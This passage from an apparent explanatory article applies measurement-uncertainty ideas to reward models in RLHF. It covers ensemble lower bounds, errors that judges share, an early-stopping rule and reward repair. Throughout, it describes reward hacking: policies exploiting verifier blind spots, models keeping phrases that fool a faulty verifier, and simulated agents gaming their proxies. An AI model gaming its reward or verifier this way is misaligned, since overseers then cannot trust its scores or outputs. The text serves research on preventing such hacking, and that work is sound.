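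These methods assume that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass. When researchers used a model's own typical mistakes as the answer key, one of the corrections failed even when it used the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method against a blind spot that the policy can learn to exploit. There is little reason to expect either to work, because the correction gives every pass the same value, whether or not it came from the blind spot.

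### Paying the lower bound

With scores instead of verdicts, a developer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such ensembles as the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. In the simplest version, the members differ only in the random numbers that start their training. The developer then pays less for answers on which they disagree:

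reward = mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the degree of caution. A more extreme rule pays the lowest score that any member gives. Here are three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| B | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9 |

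The plain mean favours A over B, but both cautious rules favour B because one model gives A a low score. The cautious rules help if that model detected a trick that the others missed, but they steer training away from a good answer if the low score is wrong.

Coste and colleagues introduced these rules for language-model rewards in 2023, and the cautious versions reduced reward hacking, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions soon afterwards, but noted that an ensemble's members can fail in the same ways. They also found that using the lowest score as the reward can work less well than using the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

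Hahami and colleagues show that a single formula covers all these rules:

reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a member's score and β sets how far to trust the ensemble. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For answer A with β = 1, the full formula gives 4.6 and the shortcut 4.5. By default, they set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so there is no separate λ to tune. They ran no experiments, and they warn that five models give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71%.

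A lower bound can help when training moves beyond the range in which the designer checked the reward. In the earlier answer-length example, a straight line fitted the true values well from 100 to 300 words but kept rising after that. An ensemble of that line and a curve that allows for diminishing returns would nearly agree up to 300 words, but at 1,000 words the line gives 6.33 points and the curve gives zero. If the reward were the lower of the two values, the best length would be 500 words, which is correct. An ensemble of five slightly different straight lines would barely reveal the error.

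### Errors that all the models share

Answer C earns 9 points under every rule. If all five models overrate flattery and the answer deserves a 5, the error can't be detected from the numbers in the table. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) states that using the lowest score as the reward prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward.

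Write each model's score as

score = true value + shared error + own error.

If the shared error has variance s² and each model's own error has variance v², the error in the mean of K models has variance

s² + v²/K.

The shared error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so the disagreement between models can be used to estimate v² but not s². With five models, s = 1 and v = 0.5, the scores for an answer have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. A developer who assumed that the errors were independent would give the mean a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√5 = 0.22 points, when the correct figure is √(1 + 0.05) = 1.02 points.

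In an uncertainty budget, s² is the covariance between any two models' errors. It corresponds to the error in the standard that a laboratory used to calibrate all ten resistors. Estimating s² requires a reference value from outside the ensemble.

The covariance seems to be large in practice. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading judge models carried about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of votes is

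K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

so nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. Adding any number of similar judges would never raise the total above 2.3. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

A developer could also check the stated uncertainty against known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give an interval for each score, adjusts the intervals on held-out data so they are wide enough, and uses them during GRPO training. It proves a guarantee about how often the intervals are right. Such guarantees usually assume that new answers resemble the held-out ones, but the paper says that a changing policy inevitably produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

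### Stopping early

Designers can also use uncertainty to decide when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains geometrically why the true reward rises and then falls. It also derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, if the designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

To explain that angle, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and a reward function is an arrow in the same space. The return rises as the point moves in the arrow's direction. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, because the frequencies cannot be negative and must be consistent with one another.

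Training on the proxy moves the point along the proxy's arrow until it hits a side, then along that side. Suppose the true arrow is 40° from the proxy's, but the designer doesn't know in which direction. The table gives the gain per unit of distance, which is the cosine of the angle between the path and the arrow.

| Angle between path and proxy | Proxy gain | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
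|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.94 |

On the last stretch the proxy reward still rises, but the true reward may fall because the path could be 100° from the true reward's direction. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, the true reward is certain to keep rising while the path is less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction. In this example θ is 40°, so the designer should stop once the path has turned 50° from the proxy's direction.

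Stopping out of caution gives up a gain of 0.94 per unit on that last stretch if the true arrow lies on the favourable side. With a 90° limit on the angle, the rule would prevent training from starting.

The limit could come from the correlation between the reward and careful expert grades, since a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of centred scores. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 37°, but if it was measured on only 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 31° to 44°, and a careful designer would use 44°. This is only a rough substitute, because the answers in the sample may not represent the directions in which training will move.

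If a proxy shared an error with the reference used to check it, the upper bound on its angle from the true reward would be too small. In the earlier comparison of reward distances, two proxies with a shared error had a correlation of 0.98 with each other (an angle of 11°), but only 0.70 with the true value (46°). A designer who trained on one proxy and mistook the other for the true value would continue until the path had turned by 79°, when the safe limit was 44°.

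The rule also requires the designer to know how each update changes the policy's action frequencies. This is practical in a small simulated environment, but a language model would probably require a crude approximation, and the guarantee might not hold under it.

### Repairing the reward

Metrologists prefer to correct a known effect rather than allow for it with a wider uncertainty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does something similar for rewards. The designer writes a proxy and supplies a reference policy, which need not be very good. The method then repeats these steps:

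1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect attempts from that policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction and add it to the proxy.

The correction stays close to zero when the proxy already ranks a pair of attempts correctly. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse attempt instead of raising it for the better one. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers think is the problem in most examples of reward hacking.

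The method was tested in four simulations with faulty rewards. A lockdown policy ignored political consequences, an insulin controller saved money but harmed the patient's health, and self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep the average speed high. In the last simulation, a robot visited a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered. Better sensors would have prevented only the tomato failure, but the method worked on all four. After two corrections, it outperformed every alternative in three of the simulations and matched the best one in the traffic simulation. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

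Neither of the method's two guarantees fully applies to these experiments. The first limits the total loss during learning, but it doesn't cover the version of the method used in the experiments. Under the second, once the trained policy stops changing from round to round, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free comparisons, but the experiments used noisy ones.

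The comparisons also came from the simulator's true reward, which is a much better reference than most designers have. A person who watched the tomatoes from the sprinkler would make the same mistake as the robot. The repair also may not last. In the insulin simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so a developer would need to keep checking.

### When the budget omits the largest error

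Suppose all raters overrate a certain style by 3 points, and nobody has noticed. The trial budget's guard band of 2.1 points is too narrow to stop such answers from passing. Reward models trained on those ratings agree with one another, so the lower bound doesn't fall. An angle estimated from the same ratings is too small, so training runs too long. Guard bands, lower bounds and the stopping rule are therefore useful mainly for errors somebody has already found and roughly measured. Random noise is the easiest of these to measure, but it is also the error that harms training least.

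Repair can still work when the uncertainty budget omits an error, because it compares the policy's current behaviour with outside judgements and doesn't need a list of errors in advance. But it works only if the people making the comparisons don't share the error.

Using a trusted reference occasionally can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept using the phrases that fooled the faulty verifier and learned to combine them with correct reasoning.

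A rough uncertainty statement can still show where to use resource-intensive checks. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based maths checkers rarely pass a wrong answer but reject many correct ones, often because of formatting. One system therefore uses a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. The designers needed to know only which way the checker usually errs. If a judge instead tends to pass wrong answers, a different checker has to recheck the answers it passed.
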